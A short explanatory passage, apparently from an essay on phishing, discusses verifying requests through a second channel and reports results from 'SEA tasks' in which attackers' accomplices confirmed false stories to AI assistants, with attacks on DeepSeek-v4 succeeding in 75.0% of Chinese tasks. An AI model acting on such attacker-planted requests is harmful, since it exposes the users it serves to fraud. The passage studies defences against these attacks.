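Ana could call the dentist's office on the number in her own records before doing anything she cannot undo. The trade-off theorem implies that no amount of thought about the email itself can replace such outside evidence. But calling takes time, so she would do it only for a few important requests.

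Checking through a second channel can also fail. In the hardest SEA tasks, accomplices controlled the contacts the assistant might call and confirmed the attacker's story. Checking also helps only if the assistant acts on what it learns. DeepSeek-v4 verified more than any other model without a special safety prompt, yet attacks on it succeeded in 75.0% of the Chinese tasks.

Some checks need no judgement from the user. HR Dive reported that, after the trial at UC San Diego Health, the researchers recommended two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct web domain. These password managers won't fill in a password on a fake site, even if the email that led there was convincing. They don't help with an email asking to change an appointment, because the sender doesn't need Ana's password for that.
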